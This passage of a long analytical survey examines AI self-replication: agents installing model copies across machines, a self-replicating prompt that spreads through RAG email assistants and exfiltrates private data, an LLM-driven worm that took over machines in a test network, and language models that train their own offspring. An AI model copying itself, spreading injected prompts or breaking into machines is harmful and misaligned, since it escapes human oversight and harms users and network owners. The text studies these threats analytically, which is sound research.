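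Pan and colleagues considered those tasks less worrying than real self-replication, because an installed public model could not go on to replicate. The Palisade results weaken this argument, since Qwen3.5 122B sometimes could in a suitable harness. A Claude agent could therefore start a line of Qwen agents without producing another Claude. Later generations would spread at Qwen's success rate, which was 19% on the first target, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 81% does not predict how fast copies would multiply, because it measures how well Claude installs another model.

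In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the first machine. In a smaller number, it downloaded them unprompted from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. These runs are harder to classify. Opus 4.6 downloaded the weights most often, and those runs are not self-replication, because the weights were still Qwen's. But if a Qwen agent downloads its own version of Qwen, the result is identical to what it would have got by copying its own file.

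An agent that creates another by downloading the public version of its own weights seems to self-replicate, if the term means that a system causes another of its kind to exist, which can do the same in turn. It isn't copying in the narrower sense, because the weights came from a third party. If the parent differs from the public version, for example because someone retrained it, a direct copy would inherit the change and a download would lose it. An agent that relies on downloads also depends on the site, which could withdraw the file.

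Counting any one component alone gives different answers:

| What happens | Weights alone | Harness alone | Prompt alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Qwen agent transfers its weights, harness and prompt | Copied | Copied | Copied | New agent of the same kind |
| The same, but it downloads identical public weights | Same weights, from another source | Copied | Copied | New agent of the same kind |
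| A Claude agent installs Qwen and passes on its prompt | Not copied | Probably not copied | Copied | New agent of a different kind |
| An agent transfers a harness and prompt that use a remote model | Not copied | Copied | Copied | No separate agent |
| A person downloads Qwen and nothing else | Copied | Not copied | Not copied | No agent |

If copying the weights is all that reproduction requires, then Qwen reproduces whenever someone downloads it, just as a page reproduces whenever someone photocopies it. This is a coherent way to count copies of a file, but it leaves out whether the copies do anything and does not distinguish a file on a disk from an agent in the middle of a task.

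Counting only the harness is worse. The harnesses that Palisade used for Qwen are public software that many people have installed. A harness also explains little about what an agent can do. In the same custom harness, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 6%.

Counting all three together fits the experiments best, because a copy that lacks any of them cannot repeat what its parent did. In the chain across four machines, the agent also had to pass on the prompt and launch the copy, or each new model server would have waited indefinitely for requests. Most of the successes in the Palisade table required only a server that answered requests. When Air and colleagues had the copying agent itself launch the next one in their container tests, Qwen3.5 122B produced a responding copy in two of 32 runs and Qwen3.6 35B in one of 16.

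Even all three together leave some cases open. An agent might compress its weights to fit a smaller machine, which would change the file and slightly alter the model's behaviour. Under the Fudan definition, the offspring would qualify if it had the same functionality, but its reply to a greeting could not establish that. Agents that share a remote model are harder to classify. Two harnesses on two laptops may pursue different tasks and have different histories, so for many purposes they are two agents, yet the company that runs the model can stop both at once. For that reason, the second harness does not meet Pan and colleagues' requirement of separateness.

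The prompt is by far the smallest of the three components and the easiest to move. If somebody else has already installed a model and a harness on a machine, only the prompt has to move there.

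## Self-replicating prompts and worms driven by language models

An email assistant that drafts replies already has a model and a harness, and anyone who knows the user's address can send it text. Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a self-replicating prompt that makes such an assistant copy the prompt into the emails it drafts. (Stav Cohen is not the Fred Cohen who defined the computer virus.) They named it Morris II, after the Internet Worm of 1988, also known as the Morris worm. The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), calls it RAGworm.

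### A prompt that email assistants copy

RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. An email assistant of this kind stores the user's correspondence. The text spreads in four steps:

1. The assistant stores an incoming email that contains the text.
2. Later, the user wants help with a different email. The assistant searches its store for related messages and gives them to the model.
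3. If the search returns the infected email, the model may follow the instructions in it. The new draft then contains a copy of the text, plus a payload such as private details from the user's other emails.
4. The draft goes out, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

Nobody has to click on anything to be infected, because software reads the text and copies it into a draft email. The user or the application chooses who receives the draft, and the next copy isn't made until the user has another email to write.

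The model uses the text in both ways that von Neumann's automaton uses its tape. It copies the instructions word for word, and it follows them to write the payload, which differs from one mailbox to the next. Unlike the automaton, it doesn't build the machine that will read the copy, because the recipient already has one.

Cohen and colleagues first tested the prompt on 50 of one author's own emails. These are the results for Google's Gemini Pro:

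| Emails given to the model | Search returns the infected one | Model then copies the text and adds the payload | Estimated rate of new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | One per 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | One per 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About one per 10 emails |

Giving the model more emails makes it more likely that the infected one is among them, but less likely that the model copies it. The overall rate is the product of these two probabilities, so it is highest with an intermediate number of emails.

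For a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. With 20 emails in the prompt, about one in five replies or expanded drafts contained both the copied text and the payload. They also simulated chains of 20 users, in which each user's draft became the next user's infected email. These chains tested only the copying, because the infected email always went into the prompt. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate stayed above 90% until the eleventh user and fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. The rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ended at 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

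Cohen and colleagues attribute the late decline to randomness in the model's output, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If every step carried the same risk of failure, a success rate of 90% at the eleventh user would fall only to about 83% by the twentieth. The later emails seem to have been harder to copy than the earlier ones, perhaps because the text around the instructions had changed.

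The researchers ran all of these experiments in a laboratory, on an assistant they had written themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the work shows such a worm is feasible but is not evidence of one on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports self-replicating prompts in OpenClaw, an agent system in large-scale use. It describes the test environments as toy sandboxes and criticizes earlier attacks of this kind for stopping after a single hop. The chains of 20 users partly address the second criticism, though those tests skipped the search step. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) describes a demonstration in which such a prompt spread without email, between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

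### Is the prompt a virus in Fred Cohen's sense?

Fred Cohen formally defined a set V of sequences as viral for a machine M if every sequence in V makes M write a member of V somewhere else. We can apply this definition here by treating the language model, the email application and its users together as M, and a set of texts as V.

Whether a text is a virus depends on M, the machine that interprets it, and the same is true of self-replicating prompts. An infected email is harmless in a plain text editor, for example. In one comparison, Cohen and colleagues kept the infected email the same and changed only the search algorithm, and the share of searches that returned the email rose from 34.7% to 57.1%.

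Fred Cohen's three conditions for spread also hold. Users share information by email, the sharing is transitive because the assistant reuses what one person sent when it writes to another, and interpretation is general enough because the model can treat any text in its prompt as an instruction. Stav Cohen and colleagues describe an ordinary prompt as code that produces data and a self-replicating prompt as code that produces code. Nisioti and colleagues cite results that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can serve as general-purpose computers. A self-replicating prompt requires much less, only that the model follow a request it finds in an email.

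The definition's requirement of a copy in every history does not fit language models. Read strictly, it excludes every prompt that can fail, however rarely, and because a language model chooses tokens at random, even a very reliable prompt sometimes fails. If a text is 400 tokens long and the model has a 99.9% chance of copying each token correctly, the chance of a perfect copy is 0.999^400, or about 67%. At 99.99% per token, the chance rises to 96%, so some histories still lack a perfect copy.

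Replacing "every history" with "some history" would be worse. A model that samples from all its possible tokens gives each one at least a tiny probability, so almost any text could lead to almost any other by chance, and even an ordinary phrase like "Good morning" would count as a virus.

Paraphrase causes a different problem, because a model might reword the instructions so thoroughly that the new text shares no phrase with the old one, yet might work just as well. Cohen and colleagues count only identical copies as successes and acknowledge that this gives a lower bound. The members of a viral set need not resemble one another, so V could include every paraphrase that works. But nobody could write that set down. The only way to tell whether a text belongs in it is to run the text on M many times and check the output, and paraphrases will work to different degrees.

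Rewording also produces heritable variation, because the next copy starts from the reworded text. Some versions might spread better than the original, but a score that counts every altered copy as a failure cannot detect this.

### A probabilistic version of the definition

The natural repair is to replace "every history" with a probability. The version below is a proposal made here and does not come from the literature:

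```
Fix a machine M, a set V of texts, a time limit T and
a probability distribution over the histories of M.

(M, V) is viral at level p if, for every v in V:
      when M starts on v, the probability that M writes
      some v′ in V in a new place within time T
      is at least p.
```

For the email assistant, a start is one request for a draft while v is in the store. The probability is taken over the model's random choices and the user's other emails, which affect whether the search returns v. The time limit T is needed because a mailbox that receives email forever would eventually produce a copy of almost anything. Fred Cohen's definition is close to the case where p is 1 and T is unlimited.

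The drawback is that somebody has to choose the distribution. A prompt can be viral at level 0.2 among Enron employees and at level 0.01 among people who write about other things. This seems unavoidable, since success in the experiments depended on the mailbox.

We can also use the probability that one attempt succeeds to examine whether copies will keep spreading. If an infected assistant makes r attempts to pass on the text, and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of new copies is rp. At the Enron experiment's rate of p = 0.2, this is 0.2r.

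- If each user sends 4 emails before deleting the infected one, rp is 0.8. One copy leads on average to 0.8 copies in the next generation, then 0.64, and by the tenth generation about 0.1. The total over all generations, including the first copy, averages five.
- If each user sends 10 emails, rp is 2. The average doubles each time and reaches 1,024 in the tenth generation.

Spread can continue indefinitely only if rp is above 1, except when a text makes exactly one copy every time. Even with rp above 1, spread can die out if the first few copies all fail by chance. With r = 10 and p = 0.2, the spread from a single infected email has about a 16% chance of dying out.

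The calculation assumes that every email goes to a different person who has not yet received the text, and that p stays constant. Both assumptions favor the worm's spread. People mostly write to the same few contacts, and the chains of 20 users suggest that p can fall over successive copies. *Here Comes the AI Worm* claims that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At p = 0.2, each client would have to send about 100 emails in that time, all to different uninfected people.

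The formula also gives the share of copies a defence must block to stop an outbreak. If rp is 2, blocking just over half is enough, and if rp is 20, the defence has to block more than 95%. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that blocks a draft if too much of the model's input reappears in it. In their tests it caught every worm, which is more than the formula requires, and raised a false alarm 1.5% of the time. A paraphrased copy would presumably be harder to catch, because less of the input would reappear.

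### A worm with a language model inside

A self-replicating prompt depends on a model that somebody else has installed. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead describe a worm that includes its own language model and uses it to work out how to get into each new machine. The group, based mainly at the University of Toronto, withheld the technical details that would help someone rebuild it.

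The worm is an agent built on a language model that anybody can download and that is small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor. The researchers did not retrain the model. The harness splits the work into eight phases and gives the model only the information relevant to the current one. Copies of the worm also share what they learn and avoid working on the same target.

Guan and colleagues released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. They made 15 runs of seven days each, with no human involvement after the start:

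| Stage | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 |
| Machines running a new copy | 20.4 |

The worm's copies reached an average of 5.1 generations, and seven in two runs. The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

The paper states that the worm controlled 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of vulnerabilities identified, gives the higher figure. The Hacker News (2026) more cautiously describes it as roughly three-quarters of the machines that the worm actively targeted.

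Gary McGraw, who runs a machine-learning security non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the result was "bigger than Mythos", an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, because small public models now suffice. David Lie called it a "wake-up call" in Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (2026), though he works at the researchers' university and is thanked in the paper for his comments. Page reports in *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026) that other experts saw less reason to panic.

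The main weakness is the test network, which The Hacker News calls deliberately vulnerable. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, every machine could reach every other, and none ran defensive software. Guan and colleagues concede all this but maintain that it doesn't limit the general threat. These conditions greatly affect rp, however. On a network where most machines are secure and some run software that detects intruders, each copy would have fewer targets and a lower chance of infecting each one, so the same worm's rp could fall below 1. We can't tell from the experiment what rp would be on a typical company network.

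### What does the worm copy?

The model chooses how to enter a machine but does little of the copying. When Guan and colleagues left installation to the model, it kept making errors, so they wrote fixed tools that package the worm's code, install what it needs and start the new copy. These tools are ordinary programs, like the copying code in earlier worms, and the model steps in when one fails. With them, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled.

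Most of the copies also had no model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines were treated as having a graphics processor. A copy on a weaker machine sends prompts to a machine that can run the model and uses the responses. In the main experiment, even the five stronger machines relied on a shared pool of processors, which the researchers supplied so that they could run several networks at once. The 20.4 copies per run were therefore copies of the harness without the model. In a separate test with real graphics processors attached, the worm also installed the model and started a complete copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

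A copy on a weak machine isn't a separate agent by the standard that Pan and colleagues set for agents that copy their own weights, because it stops working if the remote model does. The worm partly avoids this problem by switching to another processor when one goes offline. It may be more accurate to say that the whole group of machines persists and grows, as with the two overlapping programs in Tierra that could multiply only together. Fred Cohen's definition handles the case more simply. The harness can be a member of V only relative to an M that includes a remote model.

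Copies also inherit some of the information their parents have gathered, which von Neumann's automaton could not pass on. A new copy receives its parent's information about the remaining targets, and copies pass on the passwords they find. The worm also rewrote parts of its own code several times after an attempt failed. If such a copy then packaged the altered code for the next machine, its offspring would inherit the change.

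### Encoded and generated logic

Guan and colleagues distinguish between encoded and generated logic. A conventional worm runs on encoded logic. Its author wrote every method of entry in advance, so it fails on a machine where none of them applies. A language model composes generated logic after it has examined the target. If an attempt fails, the model reads the error and tries something else.

Adleman's theory seems to assume encoded logic, because his function A always maps a program p to the same infected form A(p). The Toronto worm, however, can treat two identical machines differently, depending on the model's random choices and what other copies have found.

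Still, we can restore the function by giving it more inputs. Let v be the harness and the weights, p the software on the target machine, s the random numbers the model uses, and e every text the worm reads. With these fixed, running the language model is ordinary arithmetic, and each phase has a limited number of steps. Formally, then, a fixed, computable function B(v, p, s, e) still describes the worm by giving the state of the machine after an attempted infection.

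But if e can include anything, it can include the keystrokes of a human intruder, so a rule of the same form also describes a person who breaks in by hand. This answer applies to every process that a computer could carry out on recorded inputs, so we learn almost nothing about worms from it.

It also makes later forms unpredictable. Anyone with one of Bonfante and colleagues' virus generators can work out all the later forms in advance, but here the value of B depends on texts that may not exist yet. Guan and colleagues tested this with three extra machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm read the published notices and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Nobody could have calculated those outcomes when the developers released the model, because part of the input was missing.

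Adleman's theory leaves out the difficult part of the worm's job, which is getting permission to write to a machine. The theory assumes that a program can always write its result into the environment, so its equation doesn't account for failure. After an infection, the machine holds its existing software plus a copy of the worm. The equation φ_v(p) = (v, p), which defines what Adleman called an organism, describes this result, and producing it needs no language model. On a real network, the worm uses generated logic to get permission to write, and only 44% of its attempts to gain full control succeeded.

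### Which detection theorems still hold?

All the theorems from the earlier sections still hold. Fred Cohen's proof that no detector is right about every program assumes only a text to examine and an interpreter to run it, so it applies equally to programs produced by a person, random mutation or a language model. The same is true of the proof from the halting problem.

Using a language model as the detector doesn't help either, since it is also a computable procedure. Adding randomness doesn't change this. If a detector made a limited number of random choices and was right more than half the time about every program, one could run it on every possible sequence of choices and take the majority verdict. That verdict would always be correct, which Fred Cohen's proof shows is impossible.

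The theorems require a machine that can run any program for an unlimited time. A single call to a language model doesn't meet this requirement because it stops after a limited number of tokens. If we know the complete prompt, we can calculate the probability that the model will repeat a given text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so whether the model will copy that text from that prompt is decidable. The practical difficulty is that the text could arrive alongside any of an enormous number of other emails. Once the model has tools that let it run programs and store files, the question becomes undecidable again, at least for an ideal computer with unlimited memory.

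Chess and White's virus, which no detector recognises without error, and Spinellis's, whose descendants are hard to recognise, are also still possible. These results show that hard-to-detect viruses can exist, but not that any particular worm is one of them. The Toronto worm would be fairly easy to detect, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding and it left consistent traces on the network. Its copying tools are also fixed code, which a conventional scanner could search for. A worm whose model rewrote the whole harness for each copy would have no such fixed code, and its copies could differ as much as paraphrased prompts do.

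## Language models that train their own offspring

A self-replicating prompt can change its wording as it spreads, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, but the language model behind each stayed the same. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026), an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, argues that a model that reproduces by copying its weight file cannot undergo Darwinian evolution, because exact copies have no differences for selection to act on. The manuscript, which was submitted for publication in November 2026 and has not yet passed peer review, tests some less exact ways for a model to reproduce.

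Exact copying does, however, preserve any differences that already exist. If a thousand people retrained the same public model in different ways and each version could copy itself, some versions would leave more copies than others. Once the version that left the most copies had replaced the rest, evolution would stop until something changed the weights again.

| What the offspring receives | Source of new variation | Cost of one copy |
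|---|---|---|
| The weights, exactly | None | Copying a file |
| A text that trains new weights | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model |
| The weights, with small random changes | The random changes | Copying a file |
| A text, plus training on the parent's output | Errors in writing out the text | Days on a graphics processor |
| The weights, plus a body of text for further training | Changes to that body of text | A short round of training |

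Hintze tested all of these except exact copying, which Pan and colleagues had already demonstrated, and copying followed by further training.

### A text that trains the model that writes it

In the basic experiment, a small language model writes out a text, which Hintze calls its genome. Software that Hintze calls the box then turns the text into a new model:

1. The box gives the parent model the prompt "Let there be life!" and records the text it produces.
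2. The box runs this text as a Python program in an empty folder. The program writes a second program, the trainer.
3. The box runs the trainer on a file that contains the text from step 1. The trainer builds a network with random weights and trains it to answer the prompt with that text.
4. The box gives the new model the same prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The text serves as both instructions and material to copy, like the tape of von Neumann's automaton. Unlike a quine, it doesn't have to reconstruct itself, because the box supplies it to the trainer in a file. Storing a short text in a neural network is a roundabout way to copy it, but it produces the variation, because the model samples each byte from its probabilities and even a well-trained model occasionally samples a wrong one.

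The box supplies the Python interpreter, the library of training routines, the prompt and the random choice of bytes. It never edits a text or evaluates its contents. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, by contrast, an outside program copies and mutates the candidates. The box also blocks every program's access to the network and to other models' folders, so no offspring can get its weights by copying its parent's file.

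### Inherited mutations

The first ancestor was a text of 1,791 bytes that trains a network with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and had each model write the text 20 times. The first generation made 14 exact copies, the second 15 and the third 14, which implies roughly one wrong byte in 5,000. None of the other copies produced a working model. In one, `save("offspring.model")` had become `save("ox.tering.model")`, so the box could not find the file.

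To see whether offspring inherit harmless mutations, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one copy, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of that model's children carried the change, and so did all 20 children of one of those children.

These results show inheritance over a few generations, starting from a designed ancestor. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the ancestor and the code for the box, and ran the experiments. Hintze, the sole author, wrote the prompts and checked the results. The code will become public only when a journal accepts the manuscript, so other researchers have had little chance to look for mistakes.

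Hintze also asked other models to write a genome of this kind and gave each up to five rounds to correct its errors. Five of nine leading commercial models succeeded. So did two of seven models with public weights, one with 27 billion weights and the other with 31 billion. Hintze also ran 18 mostly smaller models locally in compressed form, and none of them succeeded.

Two of the successful genomes contain a trick that almost eliminates mutation. A language model gives each possible byte a score, z, and the box turns the scores into probabilities:

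> p(byte) = exp(z / τ) / (the sum of exp(z / τ) over all bytes)

The temperature, τ, sets how random the choice is. The box fixes it at 1, and Hintze states that a replicator can therefore change its mutation rate only by memorising its text better or worse. But the genome written by GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, first multiplies all the scores by 16, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 16. If the right byte scores 3 points more than a rival, the odds in its favour are normally about 20 to 1. After the multiplication, they are about 7 × 10²⁰ to 1. This was a sensible solution because the prompt had asked for exact copies, but a lineage that used it would have almost no variation.

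### Selection for better copying

The first ancestor left little room for improvement, and nearly any change to its code was fatal. Hintze therefore designed a poor copier that mutations could change gradually. Its text ends with 48 comment lines, which the trainer reads as terms in small sums. For example, the line `#~ r=r-10` lowers the learning rate tenfold, so each training step changes the weights less. A mutation that garbles such a line removes one term from a sum and leaves the program working.

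Hintze gave 100 of these replicators a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations each per generation. A replicator that used C trillion to train its own model could make one offspring with each remaining trillion, or 40 − C in all, rounded down. Hintze then pooled the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation.

The ancestor copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations the figure was 92%, and two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which made two of the comment lines unreadable:

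| Replicator | Training cost, trillions of operations | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the network slightly larger. The larger network took more compute to train and had fewer offspring, but six times as many of them were exact copies. The second mutation raised the learning rate. All 88 working replicators in the last generation carried both mutations.

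The experiment adds selection to reproduction and inheritance, so it meets the Darwinian criterion. However, it followed a single population, which came close to extinction, with only 7 to 12 working members in generations 1 to 3. In the starting population, 39 members had also lost their offspring because of a memory failure on the computer cluster.

An earlier population did go extinct. Hintze had chosen its parents in proportion to how little computation they used to train their models, without checking whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant with ruined settings, which hardly trained its model at all, filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Ray had designed Tierra to avoid such scoring formulas.

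### Learning a task, and losing the rest

In longer experiments, Hintze followed single lineages, replacing each parent with the best of a few children. One lineage had to evolve a controller for a simple game in which blocks fall towards an agent that must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent has four sensors with a gap in the middle, so one reading cannot always distinguish the two sizes, and it needs its two bits of memory to combine several readings. The controller is a line of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory.

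A random controller handles about 47% of the blocks correctly, and the best possible controller without memory handles 77.5%. The lineage passed 77.5% within 8 steps and reached 100% at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

The trainer made this possible by training each model on eight versions of the text in which it had randomized about one controller letter in sixteen. The model's predictions became uncertain for those letters and stayed certain for the rest. A simple program that mutated the controller without a language model improved about as fast. The experiment shows that a language model can carry and vary an evolving text, but not that it does so better than ordinary software.

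Parts of the text that did not affect selection deteriorated. Even the code that varied the controller mutated, and it could then no longer produce three of the twelve letters. A second lineage carried 100 facts, written as lines of questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. A third lineage carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

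The lineage with the story was selected only for efficient and reliable copying, and it reduced the resources needed for each copy more than 20,000-fold. Part of the reduction came from losing its attention layer, which relates tokens to one another and was much of what made the replicator a language model. It could copy without this layer because a table of which byte belongs in each position is enough to reproduce a fixed text.

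### When the weights are the genome

Hintze then reversed the arrangement. The parent's weights produced the text of a program that copied them directly to the offspring with small random changes. This avoids the computation needed for training. The text also contained a controller for the falling-block game, and replicators with better controllers left more offspring.

The model had 10,761 weights. At the highest mutation rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so copies had about one altered weight on average. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers improved from 50% to an average of 57–60%, and none came close to perfect. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations that broke the copying program accumulated faster than selection removed them.

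Twelve populations survived at that rate by ceasing to mutate. In each, the line of the program that changes the weights had acquired the characters `#0` near its start. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. Replicators with this fault took over because none of their offspring suffered a fatal mutation. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them went extinct.

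Programs in Tierra and Avida could not stop mutating in this way, because the simulated computer introduced the errors. Hintze concludes that Darwinian evolution in language models may limit itself, since the models can reduce their own mutation rate to zero. The experiments support this for an unchanging task and replicators that do not interact. If there were parasites, as in Tierra, a lineage that stopped varying could not evolve resistance and might lose to one that kept varying.

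### Teaching a child what the parent knows

The earlier models had learned little beyond their own text. For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a public language model with 0.6 billion weights. It was too small to write a genome without being trained to, so Hintze trained it to produce one.

When the box runs this genome, it samples text from the parent and trains a new network on it. The network starts with random weights and learns to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the tokens the parent picked. It occasionally trains on the genome too.

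After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes the child wrote worked, and many were exact. Its general knowledge lagged far behind. Hintze measured this with seven standard tests:

> recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

After training on two billion tokens, the child recovered an average of about a third of its parent's above-chance score. For example, on a test where guessing gives 25% and the parent scores 61%, a child with a recovery of one third would score 37%. The best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the experiment can't determine whether more training would close the gap. The child kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about, and imitated the parent best on the kind of text the parent generates without a prompt.

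The original Qwen3 model was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as the child. Training Hintze's child still took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. A genome from a child trained on 800 million tokens went on to train a grandchild, but Hintze reports measurements only for the first generation and expects each later one to lose more.

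Hintze calls evolving a population of good copies this way "currently infeasible". Training one child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days on a consumer card, and training a hundred would take the same card about four and a half years. That is too long for a hobbyist, but a company with a hundred cards could train the whole generation in 16 days. Hintze estimates that such a child would retain about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. That figure presumably refers to factual questions, since the curve for the seven tests levels off well below two thirds. For a company, the loss of knowledge therefore seems a bigger obstacle than the computing required.

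### Inheriting what the parent learned

Damage to the body of von Neumann's automaton does not reach its offspring. Changes to a language model can, depending on how it reproduces. Suppose someone teaches a parent model a new fact. If the parent passes on only a text used to train new weights, the child normally doesn't learn the fact, though it would inherit any change that the lesson made to the text. If the parent copies its weights, the child inherits the fact. A child trained on its parent's samples may or may not learn it.

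Copying the weights and then training the copy further would let a lineage accumulate what each generation learned. Researchers have built parts of such a system, including models that write their own training data, but Hintze knows of no system in which offspring inherit training text that mutates and undergoes selection.

Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Hintze describes the untested method as "Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian Evolution" and so doesn't count it as life under the Darwinian definition. This exclusion seems mistaken, because the Darwinian criterion requires inherited differences that affect reproduction but doesn't require them to arise at random. If models that chose better training texts left more copies, and the copies inherited the benefit, the lineage would meet the criterion.

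Lamarckian inheritance might also be much faster. Biologists and AI researchers have warned that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary. One of the researchers, Luc Steels, called the potential speed "deeply alarming".

### Breeders and ecosystems

Steels gave this warning with the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its subject is "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from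 an open environment and control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in such an environment reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, is the long version of a critical letter he published in the same journal. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he disputes how close such evolution is. He considers present AI systems domesticated because people decide which versions to keep, and they mostly choose obedient and helpful ones.

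In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents and keeps the promising versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry saw it as moving gradually towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. He seems right about this case, since the agents succeed by solving the problems set for them rather than by spreading on their own.

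Public weights are a harder case because anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Müller and his co-authors see this as more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of people bred without any central plan. On his account, an AI that criminals select for attacking computers is still a product of breeding, though it may do great harm. The distinction helps to explain where an AI's traits come from.

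The strongest argument against domestication as a safeguard is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that allows people to control other species. Farmers select cows for traits such as milk yield, which don't make the animals harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while the Palisade experiments suggest that an agent that is good at installing software has most of the skills it needs to copy itself. The chess comparison therefore doesn't show that more capable agents will remain easy to control, even if ability alone gives them no inclination to escape.

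Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite the experiments in which agents copied their own weights as a possible route to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that such testing carries some risk but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics.

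### What Hintze's experiments add to the dispute

Hintze's experiments came after these writers' work, but several of the results bear on their arguments. The results mostly support Boudry's view of how close an ecosystem is. The agents that Müller and colleagues cite made exact copies of themselves, so they produced no new variants. Evolving the weights directly worked badly, and teaching lost most of the parent's knowledge.

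But people can supply the missing variation by retraining public models. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI models already meet the conditions for evolution, because people copy them, versions differ, and people use some versions more than others. Models do evolve in the sense that photocopied chain letters do, with people doing the copying and much of the selecting.

Hintze's results lend some support to Müller and colleagues on the safety of breeding. The population that went extinct had a human breeder, whose criterion rewarded a replicator that could not reproduce. In the falling-block lineage, selection was based only on the game score, and an unnoticed mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for each copy. These systems are tiny and nothing dangerous followed, but they show how a breeder can get an unwanted result by measuring the wrong thing.

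The loss of unselected content also matters for domestication. If docility behaves like Hintze's facts, it will last only while somebody keeps selecting for it. But it may behave differently, because it isn't a separate passage that can decay while everything else keeps working. Biology offers no simple rule either. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but that some return to it successfully.

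Müller and his co-authors also compared imperfect containment to antibiotics, since both favour whatever survives them. Boudry agrees that escaped replicators would be hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe. When Hintze penalised exact copying, the populations died out instead of evolving a way round the penalty. Each population had only 100 members and few possible ways to adapt, so the result is weak evidence of what a large population on the open internet would do.

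Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce without something to measure. They suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" and propose five properties to check. Applied to three of the systems described so far, their list gives these answers:

| Property | Hintze's population of 100 | Palisade's agents | Toronto worm |
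|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passes on text, code or settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces variation | Yes, through copying errors | No, the copying is exact | Yes, by sometimes rewriting its code |
| Undergoes selection | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Has access to other computers | No | Yes, to vulnerable test machines | Yes, on an isolated network |

Hintze's replicators evolved inside a sandbox with no network access. The agents and the worm reached other machines, but those experiments did not measure whether some variants spread better than others. Hintze thinks someone could already evolve a small replicator to exploit a security weakness. With network access, it could have all five properties and still be far less capable than the models behind chatbots.

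## Autonomy and goals in self-copying systems

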